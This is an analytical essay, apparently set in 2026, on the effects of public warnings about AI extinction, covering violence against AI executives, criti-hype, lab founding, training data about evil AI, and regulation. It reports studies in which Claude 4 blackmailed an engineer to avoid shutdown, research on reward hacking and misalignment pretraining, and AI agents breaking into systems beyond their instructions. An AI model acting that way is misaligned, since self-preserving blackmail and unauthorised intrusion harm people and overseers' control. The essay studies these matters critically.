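A warning causes an attack, in the everyday sense, if the attack would not have happened without it. A speaker foresees an attack if they realise that the warning may lead someone to commit one. The speaker is responsible, in the sense of deserving blame, only if they also did something wrong, such as encouraging the attack or taking a risk that the value of the warning did not justify.

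The warnings probably helped shape Moreno-Gama's beliefs, since he named the people who had persuaded him. It is less clear whether the warnings caused the attack. If he threw the firebomb, psychosis, hatred of Altman and admiration for the public's response to Mangione may all have contributed, and he might have chosen another target if he had never heard of superintelligence.

More than a year before the attack, Perkins, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that extreme messages about extinction would lead to terrorism against data centres or people in AI. After Kirchner disappeared, people in the movement could hardly call the danger unimaginable. But they could foresee that someone might attack without having any idea who it would be.

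Foreseeing violence doesn't by itself make a speaker responsible for it. A newspaper that exposes a negligent surgeon can foresee that a bereaved relative might attack the surgeon, but the public still needs to know about the negligence. The paper would deserve some blame if it also printed the surgeon's home address, because readers don't need that. According to a post quoted by thezvi, a local newspaper in San Francisco did something similar when it printed Altman's address and a picture of the house in a report on the gunfire. Thezvi thought this was the most irresponsible reaction of all.

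Critics sometimes use the term "stochastic terrorism" for speech that makes an attack likely without anyone knowing who will carry it out. The term is useful for describing the speech of someone who repeatedly calls an enemy vermin and hints that followers should act. It is too broad if it covers every frightening statement an unstable person might hear, including warnings about climate change, vaccines or a dishonest election. American law is much narrower. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, the government can punish speech as incitement only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

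Even if Moreno-Gama was too ill to be fully responsible for his actions, the people he had been listening to are to blame only if they did something wrong themselves.

### What a truthful warner could change

One response, which some of thezvi's opponents demanded, is to stop warning people about extinction at all. If the danger is real, that would do too much harm, because a government can't respond to a risk nobody is allowed to mention. Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to rely on facts instead of fear, which is less helpful advice for someone who thinks the facts are frightening.

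Thezvi, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, advises people who share that belief to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and not to say that the companies brought an attack on themselves, even if they think it is true. Thezvi says they may still give a probability of extinction, or say that if anyone builds superintelligence everyone will die, because that describes cause and effect without accusing anybody. This distinction is sensible, because a listener can accept Hubinger's 10 percent estimate without hating anyone, while calling someone a "mass murderer" makes them a villain and adds nothing to the estimate. Thezvi also accepts calling an advanced AI model a "weapon of mass destruction", which is less convincing because the phrase implies that somebody intends to use it.

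Campaigners can also be careful with calls to act. In December 2025 Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A campaigner who says something similar should say what the action is and explain why hurting people would be wrong and useless. The explanation is worth including because when Longview asked Moreno-Gama about killing Altman, his only objection was that it wouldn't achieve much.

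Groups that run public forums have a harder job. When Moreno-Gama joined Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Longview's reporters saw the same question, messaged him to ask what he meant, and learned about his interest in attacking executives. A moderator could also ask, then urge the person to get help or, if the answer was alarming enough, call the police.

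## Whether warnings sell AI and speed up the race to build it

Most people who warn about AI want companies to build it more slowly, or not at all. Some critics think the warnings speed up the work instead. Calling a product dangerous may advertise its power and attract money. Talk of a technology that will decide the future may inspire ambitious people to found AI companies and make governments want what those companies build. And since language models learn from what people write, predictions that AI will turn on us may teach it to do so.

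### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology but presents the technology as harmful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow: people who warn that Meta has built a sort of mind-control ray for selling things are repeating what Meta would like investors to believe. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* describes criti-hype as a kind of doomerism that Vice's own technology reporters are often fond of.

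After Coxon resigned, several writers applied the idea to AI. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when insiders say their product could wipe out humanity, they are claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Luccioni and LaCroix, who see the alarm as a moral panic led by the industry, write that saying a technology could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power". The essayist in Prospect, drawing on Emily Bender, adds that the warnings advertise the speakers as well as the technology, since reporters treat anyone from the industry as an expert, whether they promote AI or warn about it, and put outside critics in a "sceptics box".

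In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, thinks a warning about AI can be sincere and still work as advertising. Serazio jokes that a machine that could end civilisation can surely deal with your email. In Serazio's view, companies that want enormous sums of money need to look as if they are selling the most powerful technology in history.

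Criti-hype is a fault only if the boast it repeats is false. Doctorow doubts that the mind-control ray exists. But some of AI's power is real, as the Hugging Face attack and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed, so a warning that mentions it may be accurate. An accurate warning could still attract investment and speed up AI development, which would be harmful even though the warning didn't distort the risk.

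### Warnings that cost the speaker money

Someone who gives up money to deliver a warning is probably not advertising. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, and Anthropic gave up sales when it stopped the general release of new frontier models in November. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians used September's warnings to call for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. It concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure". It also notes that whistleblowers can promote themselves by speaking out, and may get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

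Other warnings require less sacrifice from the companies that issue them. *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 opinion piece in The Straits Times, notes that Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023, but that he and his peers had since turned to warning about lost jobs and cyberattacks. Anthropic had just said that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because it could find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. It gave the model to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, and publicised the decision with a slick video.

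A company that restricts a model's release loses some sales at first, but banks and software companies also learn that the model finds flaws other tools miss. That advertises the model better than talk of extinction does, because customers might want to buy that ability, while extinction warnings are mostly about machines that nobody can buy yet.

The Straits Times columnist also cites research, going back to the 1940s, that people find an argument more persuasive when the speaker admits its weaknesses. This effect might help an executive who admits that a chatbot makes mistakes. Saying that the product may one day overpower humanity is a different kind of admission, because it isn't about how well the product works.

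Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. They advertise help with tasks such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If fear sold AI to the public, companies would probably use it in their own advertising. Investors may respond differently, because they are buying a share of what AI might become.

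### What investors say and do

Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts and investors about this two days after Coxon's resignation. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said the question of whether a company might end civilisation did not come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger was, if anything, good for the companies. If AI is that powerful, Singh argued, businesses and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves, even though such spending used to be optional. Singh added that companies want attention while they are presenting themselves to investors before a stock market listing.

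The investor Paul Kedrosky, however, told Peck that some shareholders feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute theirs. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure, such as the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value.

These are a few opinions gathered in a hurry, and they suggest more that investors ignore the warnings than that investors pay for them. Share prices would be better evidence. Researchers could run an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price just after a piece of news with the change in the rest of the market. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public share price in September, so a study of Coxon's post would have to use the share prices of suppliers and partners such as Nvidia.

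Anthropic went public on November 19 in the largest offering on record. The Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. The warnings did not ruin the sale, though Big Technology had thought they might, but nobody knows what price the shares would have reached without them. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, which is reason enough for investors to want the stock.

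Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week. On November 30 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had stopped general releases, and by December 4, according to Fortune, the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price. Criti-hype may not explain the rise, because trading had been volatile throughout, and the same Fortune article covered reports that growth was stalling at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

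The claim that warnings about AI serve as advertising for it is plausible but weakly supported. It rests mainly on reasoning about what should impress investors and on remarks by a few analysts who disagree with each other.

### Companies founded by people who had heard the warnings

There is much better evidence that the warnings helped create the leading AI companies. Yudkowsky used to host an annual AI conference with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

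Fear of Google then helped to produce OpenAI. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, partly because of disagreements over safety, founded Anthropic. By Coxon's account, his colleagues at Anthropic still reasoned the same way five years later.

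In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this to one of his fiercest critics, but his own writing from 2015 supports it.

Each founder feared that someone less careful would build superintelligence first, and each new company added a competitor for the next founder to fear. Warnings can have this effect even when everyone involved is sincere. A listener who accepts that superintelligence is coming and that most people would handle it badly may conclude that nobody should build it, as Yudkowsky did, or that they should build it themselves.

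It is harder to say how much sooner AI arrived because of the warnings. Google started its own deep learning team in 2011, before it bought DeepMind. In 2017, Google researchers trying to improve machine translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Yann LeCun, who ridicules the idea that AI could cause human extinction, led Meta's AI laboratory for years. Large companies thus had commercial reasons to develop AI, and most of the means, even without fearing it.

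OpenAI did a great deal to set the pace of AI development. It bet early on making language models much larger, and it released ChatGPT when Google was still holding back a similar chatbot. If OpenAI would not have existed without the warnings, the warnings may have brought the commercial race forward by a few years. But they also inspired much of the research on keeping AI under control, and even if we knew how many years earlier the race began, we would have to weigh that against the research. The evidence is strong that the warnings influenced the founders, but it leaves open whether they made AI arrive much earlier or made it more dangerous.

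### Marcus and Mock on the doomers' own goal

Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in early 2026 over how the government could use Claude. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web, the government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Marcus writes that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then got "the more pliant Sam Altman" to sign a contract full of loopholes.

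New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes at length a March 2 essay in which Casey Mock blames the doomers. Mock compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who has seen a Happy Meal advertisement in every commercial break and is then driven past a McDonald's. The advertisements stand for the claims by rationalists and effective altruists, over most of a decade, that AI is the most consequential technology in history and that whoever controls it controls the future. Mock argues that once politicians and the press had accepted this, the case for governing AI like any other technology was lost.

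Mock thinks the rationalists failed to foresee this because they assume that powerful people know their own interests and respond sensibly to clear arguments. They spent years preparing for machines that disobey their makers, but apparently did not consider what an impulsive official would do after hearing that such a machine would decide the course of history.

Marcus agrees, arguing that people who wanted to slow AI down only sped it up. In his account, their claims that AGI was near gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Governments then began to use unreliable systems in war, which could accidentally escalate a conflict. He thinks the biggest consequence of their campaign has been to make AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be.

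Neither writer shows that Hegseth was listening to doomers. AI executives, who had contracts to sell, were also telling Washington how powerful their products were. Marcus says only that the hype "perhaps in part" explains Hegseth's aggression. Military interest in AI is also older than most of the public alarm, and it can come from practical needs, such as having too much drone footage to watch, rather than beliefs about superintelligence. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to analyse such footage, and China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

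Marcus partly concedes the point when he writes that the United States and China will both have their own language models "no matter what". If so, the warnings did not create the competition, though they may have made it more frantic. His argument also depends on his belief that the doomers oversold the technology, a belief that has become harder to defend since March. Officials need less persuading that AI matters when they can see what it does.

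### Why a warning may not stop a race

Even so, Marcus and Mock are right to worry about which part of a warning officials remember. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let one group dominate the world. Officials who hear that AI might kill everyone have a reason to stop its development, but they also have a reason to speed it up if they hear that whoever builds it first might dominate the world.

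A simple model with invented numbers shows how the second reason can outweigh the first. Suppose a government values winning the race at +1, a rival's victory at −1 and extinction at −9, and p is the probability that the winner's AI kills everyone. If the rival has agreed to stop, the government gets 0 by stopping too and (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p, by racing alone. It should therefore stop if p is above 10 percent.

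If the rival will race regardless, holding back is worth −(1 − p) − 9p, where p is the probability of extinction. Joining, with an even chance of winning, is worth −9p, because the possible victory and defeat cancel out. Joining is better by 1 − p, which is positive unless extinction is certain. The government would hold back only if it thought its own entry made extinction considerably more likely. When p is 20 percent, its entry would have to raise that probability by about nine percentage points.

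In this model, an alarming estimate of the danger makes a government stop only if it expects its rival to stop too. Yudkowsky's insistence on a worldwide ban makes sense for that reason. His claim that nobody would win also fits the model, because it removes the incentive to race. Campaigners who stress how much power AI will give its owner, and say little about an agreement, make the race more attractive.

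The evidence that warnings have pushed governments to race is weak. It consists largely of one dispute, which AI's ordinary usefulness could explain, and nobody has shown that officials would have acted differently if they had never heard of superintelligence.

### Training models on stories about bad AI

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, which follows, developers reward it for answers they like or for solving problems. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Turner (2025) worried that a model trained on many accounts of AI betraying people will behave as those accounts lead it to expect. A reader suggested training a small model on Yudkowsky's writing to see whether it got worse. Someone replied that it would be more interesting to mix gloomy text into ordinary pretraining data.

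In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than a leading model has. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI and of evil machines, about 9 percent of the data. They gave a third model extra documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves badly, and a fourth model extra documents in which the AI behaves well. Other AI models wrote the extra documents, which made up about 1 percent of the training text.

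Tice and colleagues then asked each model 4,174 questions with one acceptable and one misaligned answer. In one question, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The extra documents described situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions, but not those in the rest. The models chose the misaligned answer this often:

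| Training text | Questions like the extra documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The bad stories raised the rate by only six points on the questions they resembled and did not raise it on the others. A model that guessed at random would score 50 percent. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the blocklist removed news, fiction and everyday talk about AI along with the warnings, so the result cannot show how much of that effect came from the warnings.

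The amount of text matters too. One percent of the 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) used in the main stage of pretraining is five billion, or more than a million essays of 3,000 words each. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that a single scenario such as its own *AI 2027* is a negligible share of the training text, which seems right given these figures.

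### How much survives later training

After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, the one trained on the bad stories chose misaligned answers less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already learned what it looks like. The good stories still helped after post-training. With instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Some other versions, trained on the bad stories only towards the end of pretraining, remained worse after post-training.

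In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, its small reasoning model from 2025. One copy read 340 million tokens of good stories, another read the same amount of bad ones, and a third read neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On the original questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. On seven tests of behaviour in conversation, the copy that read bad stories did at least as well as the copy that read neither. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

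The best evidence that such text affects a finished product comes from Anthropic. In tests with made-up scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this to gaps in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversation and rarely covered situations where the model could take actions. The researchers think Claude treated the prompt in those situations as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

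Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. In similar experiments, the improvement lasted through further training.

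The success of good stories does not prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. A stricter test would be to remove the bad stories from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it still blackmails anyone. And if science fiction is to blame, people who warn about AI are only partly responsible, since films already featured murderous computers in 1968, when HAL 9000 appeared in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

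Kutasov and colleagues' explanation weakens one of the AI Futures Project's arguments. In an essay published when Claude 4 was current, the project argued that post-training matters much more than pretraining, since Claude behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. A commenter objected that a model might return to the characters it had learned in pretraining when it met a situation that post-training had not covered, which is roughly what Kutasov and colleagues think happened.

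Two studies from September 2026, neither of which used warnings about AI catastrophe, suggest that what a model learns from documents is often shallow. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models of up to 110 billion parameters choose trading ships in an imaginary world. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair principles instead of maximising profit, then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the practice examples with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

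In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added documents that described reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score, as acceptable. They hoped this would keep a model that later learned to cheat from becoming broadly misaligned. The documents changed how the models talked about cheating, but models that learned to cheat still became broadly misaligned.

These results are reassuring about gloomy text, but they also suggest that giving AI cheerful stories to read may not make it safe. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that text about AI can change how a model behaves, at least in a small model or on questions closely related to that text, but weak evidence that public warnings have made any finished product more dangerous.

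If the effect proved serious, the companies could deal with it more easily than the public, because they choose their models' training data. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes three remedies: leaving out stories of harmful AI, labelling them as bad so that the model learns not to imitate them, and adding stories of benevolent AI. Leaving stories out works only if developers catch about 90 percent of them, whereas a model trained on labelled stories may recognise a bad one that nobody labelled.

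Leaving some technical writing out of a model's training data may still be the best choice. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed descriptions of how researchers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching. A company can exclude such papers from the training data while researchers continue to publish them.

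## How the alarm changed politics and regulation

On September 14, 2026, six days after Coxon resigned, President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. On September 29, he signed a safety agreement with leaders of six technology companies. By December, nonprofits had sued to stop work on the most advanced AI, Britain had proposed an international agreement, and Anthropic had put off training its next model.

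Coxon's post can't have caused all of this, because it followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents and came eight weeks before the American midterm elections. Responses that began before September 8 had other causes, and those that deal mainly with hacking probably owe more to the hacks than to the post. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies working on AI safety and cybersecurity, is a clear example. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, launched it after the July incidents, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

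### "Doomer" as a political label

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, was attacking Anthropic's warnings well before most politicians had noticed them. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account from Freedom Bunker, quotes a May 2025 podcast in which he said it was legitimate to worry about superintelligence growing beyond our control, but that Anthropic hyped such concerns beyond the evidence and had "an agenda".

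By September 2026, Sacks was mostly questioning the motive behind the alarm. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. After Coxon's post, he and his co-hosts suggested that the uproar was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election.

Trump added warnings about AI to a list of supposed hoaxes that already included the Russia investigation and climate change. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he wrote that people who say AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for the neighbourhood are "the same people" who had warned about the climate. He is wrong about the data centres at least, because so many Americans oppose having one nearby that the opponents must include many of his voters.

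That month a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the memo accused effective altruism of building "the AI-doom pipeline" and of preferring shrimp to families. The memo placed Amodei at the foundation of the movement, although he says he isn't a member. The quoted passages are about the movement's values, which have little bearing on whether AI agents can escape control.

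This is a much less careful version of Cegłowski's outside argument, and it doesn't explain away the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI itself disclosed.

The label didn't stop the White House from dealing with Amodei. Four days after Axios published its story about the memo, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's man of the moment* that Amodei had been to a private dinner with Trump.

Warnings about AI did not cause the Trump administration's dislike of AI rules. In February 2025, weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. Talk of extinction was a convenient target for the administration, but Trump might have found another target without it.

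### Huang's answer, and Beijing's

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has opposed the warnings more persistently than anyone else in the industry. In June 2025 he said Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, and Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). In a podcast interview reported by Windows Central in January 2026, Huang said that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative". By April he was blaming executives with a "God complex" for the stigma around AI (The National, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma*).

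Two days after Coxon resigned, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry had products to launch. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). He answered Coxon directly on September 18, telling CBS News that there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world and that scaring people was irresponsible (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) quotes him speculating about the motives of those giving the warnings, then admitting that he did not know what they were. Five days after the CBS interview, he told an audience "Enough predictions", which Scribner (2026) used as a headline.

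Zero percent is also a more confident prediction than Hubinger's. Price would ask Huang to show that the risk was below about one in ten million, and calling the warnings "not grounded in science" doesn't show that. Huang's motives are open to question too, since a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine optimist.

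Huang argued more convincingly that existing laws on product liability and unauthorized entry were enough, and that companies should face those before anyone wrote new ones. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, and the threat of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful. But American computer crime law mostly punishes intentional break-ins, so it is hard to apply when nobody told the agents to break in. Lawsuits also come after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

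The Chinese government's complaint of "fearmongering" was a response to Amodei, not Coxon. At the foreign ministry's briefing the day after Coxon resigned, reporters asked about an AI-assisted tool for hacking WeChat and American claims that Chinese laboratories were stealing from American models, but not about Coxon, according to the transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*. In his essay on pacing, published on September 12, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world and called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Two days later, a ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb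 China's AI development* (2026).

Beijing objected more to containment than to talk of catastrophe. The day before, China's minister of state security had published his own warning about foreign models that could find security flaws at scale. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. In his essay, Amodei did ask China to help slow AI down while asking Washington to hold China back.

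### Do companies want rules that shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving the companies in it. Fixed costs can do this. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.01 percent of revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion, but all of the revenue at a start-up that brings in $5 million.

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He attributed the proposal to Amodei and Hassabis. Vance said in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) that companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Huang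 said in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

These critics don't agree about what the companies want. Trump wondered why chief executives would ask for rules that could cripple their own businesses. Huang later told CBS that the companies were really asking for relief from existing laws. Huang and Sacks could both be right if the companies want a federal system that replaces stricter state laws and is too expensive for small competitors.

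The companies' positions on legislation are better evidence of their motives than suspicion is. California's catastrophic risk bill of 2024 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared most start-ups and been of little use to a company using fear to burden small rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Some investors and start-ups had a more reasonable worry about competition, which was that the bill would discourage large companies from releasing open-weight models that anyone can download and adapt.

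In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's next attempt to regulate AI, which became law and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic. Amodei also opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, although it would have spared his company the work of complying with state laws.

OpenAI has been less consistent. Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models in 2023, told senators in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous, and asked for government help again in 2026. OpenAI's proposed federal framework includes severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Large companies would find such requirements easier to meet than small ones. But OpenAI's changes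 of position look more like responses to political pressure than part of a long-term plan to capture its regulator.

The charge of self-interest fits chip exports better. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) argues that Anthropic depends on keeping its models closed and expensive, so cheap open-weight models threaten it. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the export limits that Amodei supports make them harder to build. Both his profits and his stated fears give him reason to support the limits, so his support is weak evidence of which one motivates him. Wilcox also notes that a communications firm sought interviews for Coxon, implying that this casts doubt on the warning. The firm's involvement shows that someone wanted publicity for Coxon, but Coxon was accusing Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and it is hard to see how publicizing that served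 the company.

Large companies can also gain an advantage without any law. In August 2026 officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to discuss how the government would handle the most advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy because the rulebook was not public. Companies that attended such a meeting know what they must do to get a model released, which their competitors have to guess.

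A rule can be good even if some of its supporters have bad motives. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws increased their sales. Legislators who suspect AI companies of supporting regulation out of self-interest can publish the standards, exempt small developers and let someone other than the companies choose the auditors. Vance's suspicion would be justified if the companies then lost interest in regulation.

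### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia each promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

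The hacks best explain the accord's contents. It covers biological and chemical threats, but the companies also promised controls to keep their models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Several signatories had recently admitted that their models had done this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise describes the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures.

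The alarm and the election probably explain the timing of the voluntary pact. Two weeks earlier, Trump had said that AI needed no guardrail but himself, and Democrats were using the issue against him. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, compared the country to a car on a dark, wet road with its headlights off and a president asleep, according to CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The pact let Trump respond without giving up his opposition to regulation. Sacks treated it as settling the matter, while Amodei called it "a start".

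Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Auditors will therefore start work a month before they have standards to check the companies against. It will be clear whether the accord is substantial once those standards are set.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Bostrom's term now also covers systems such as chatbots on government websites, so anyone who wants to warn officials about superintelligence will have to explain which kind they mean.

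### A lawsuit, two governments and a delayed model

On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The alarm explains this lawsuit better than it explains any other response, because those warnings make up much of the plaintiffs' argument.

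The nonprofits may struggle to win. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law generally have to show they lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm hasn't happened. But even a failed case could change what executives say. If people suing the company can use a warning against it, its lawyers will advise executives to stay silent, and the public could lose information it needs. The case also gives companies a reason not to exaggerate the danger to impress investors.

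Also in November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The reference to models escaping constraints suggests that the summer's incidents mattered more than Coxon did.

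Beijing also had diplomatic reasons to talk about safety. On August 30, nine days before Coxon resigned, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that before any substantive talks, the United States must prove its AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). A government can believe AI is dangerous and also find the danger useful in negotiations. China's requirements for its own companies will be better evidence of its concern than an essay.

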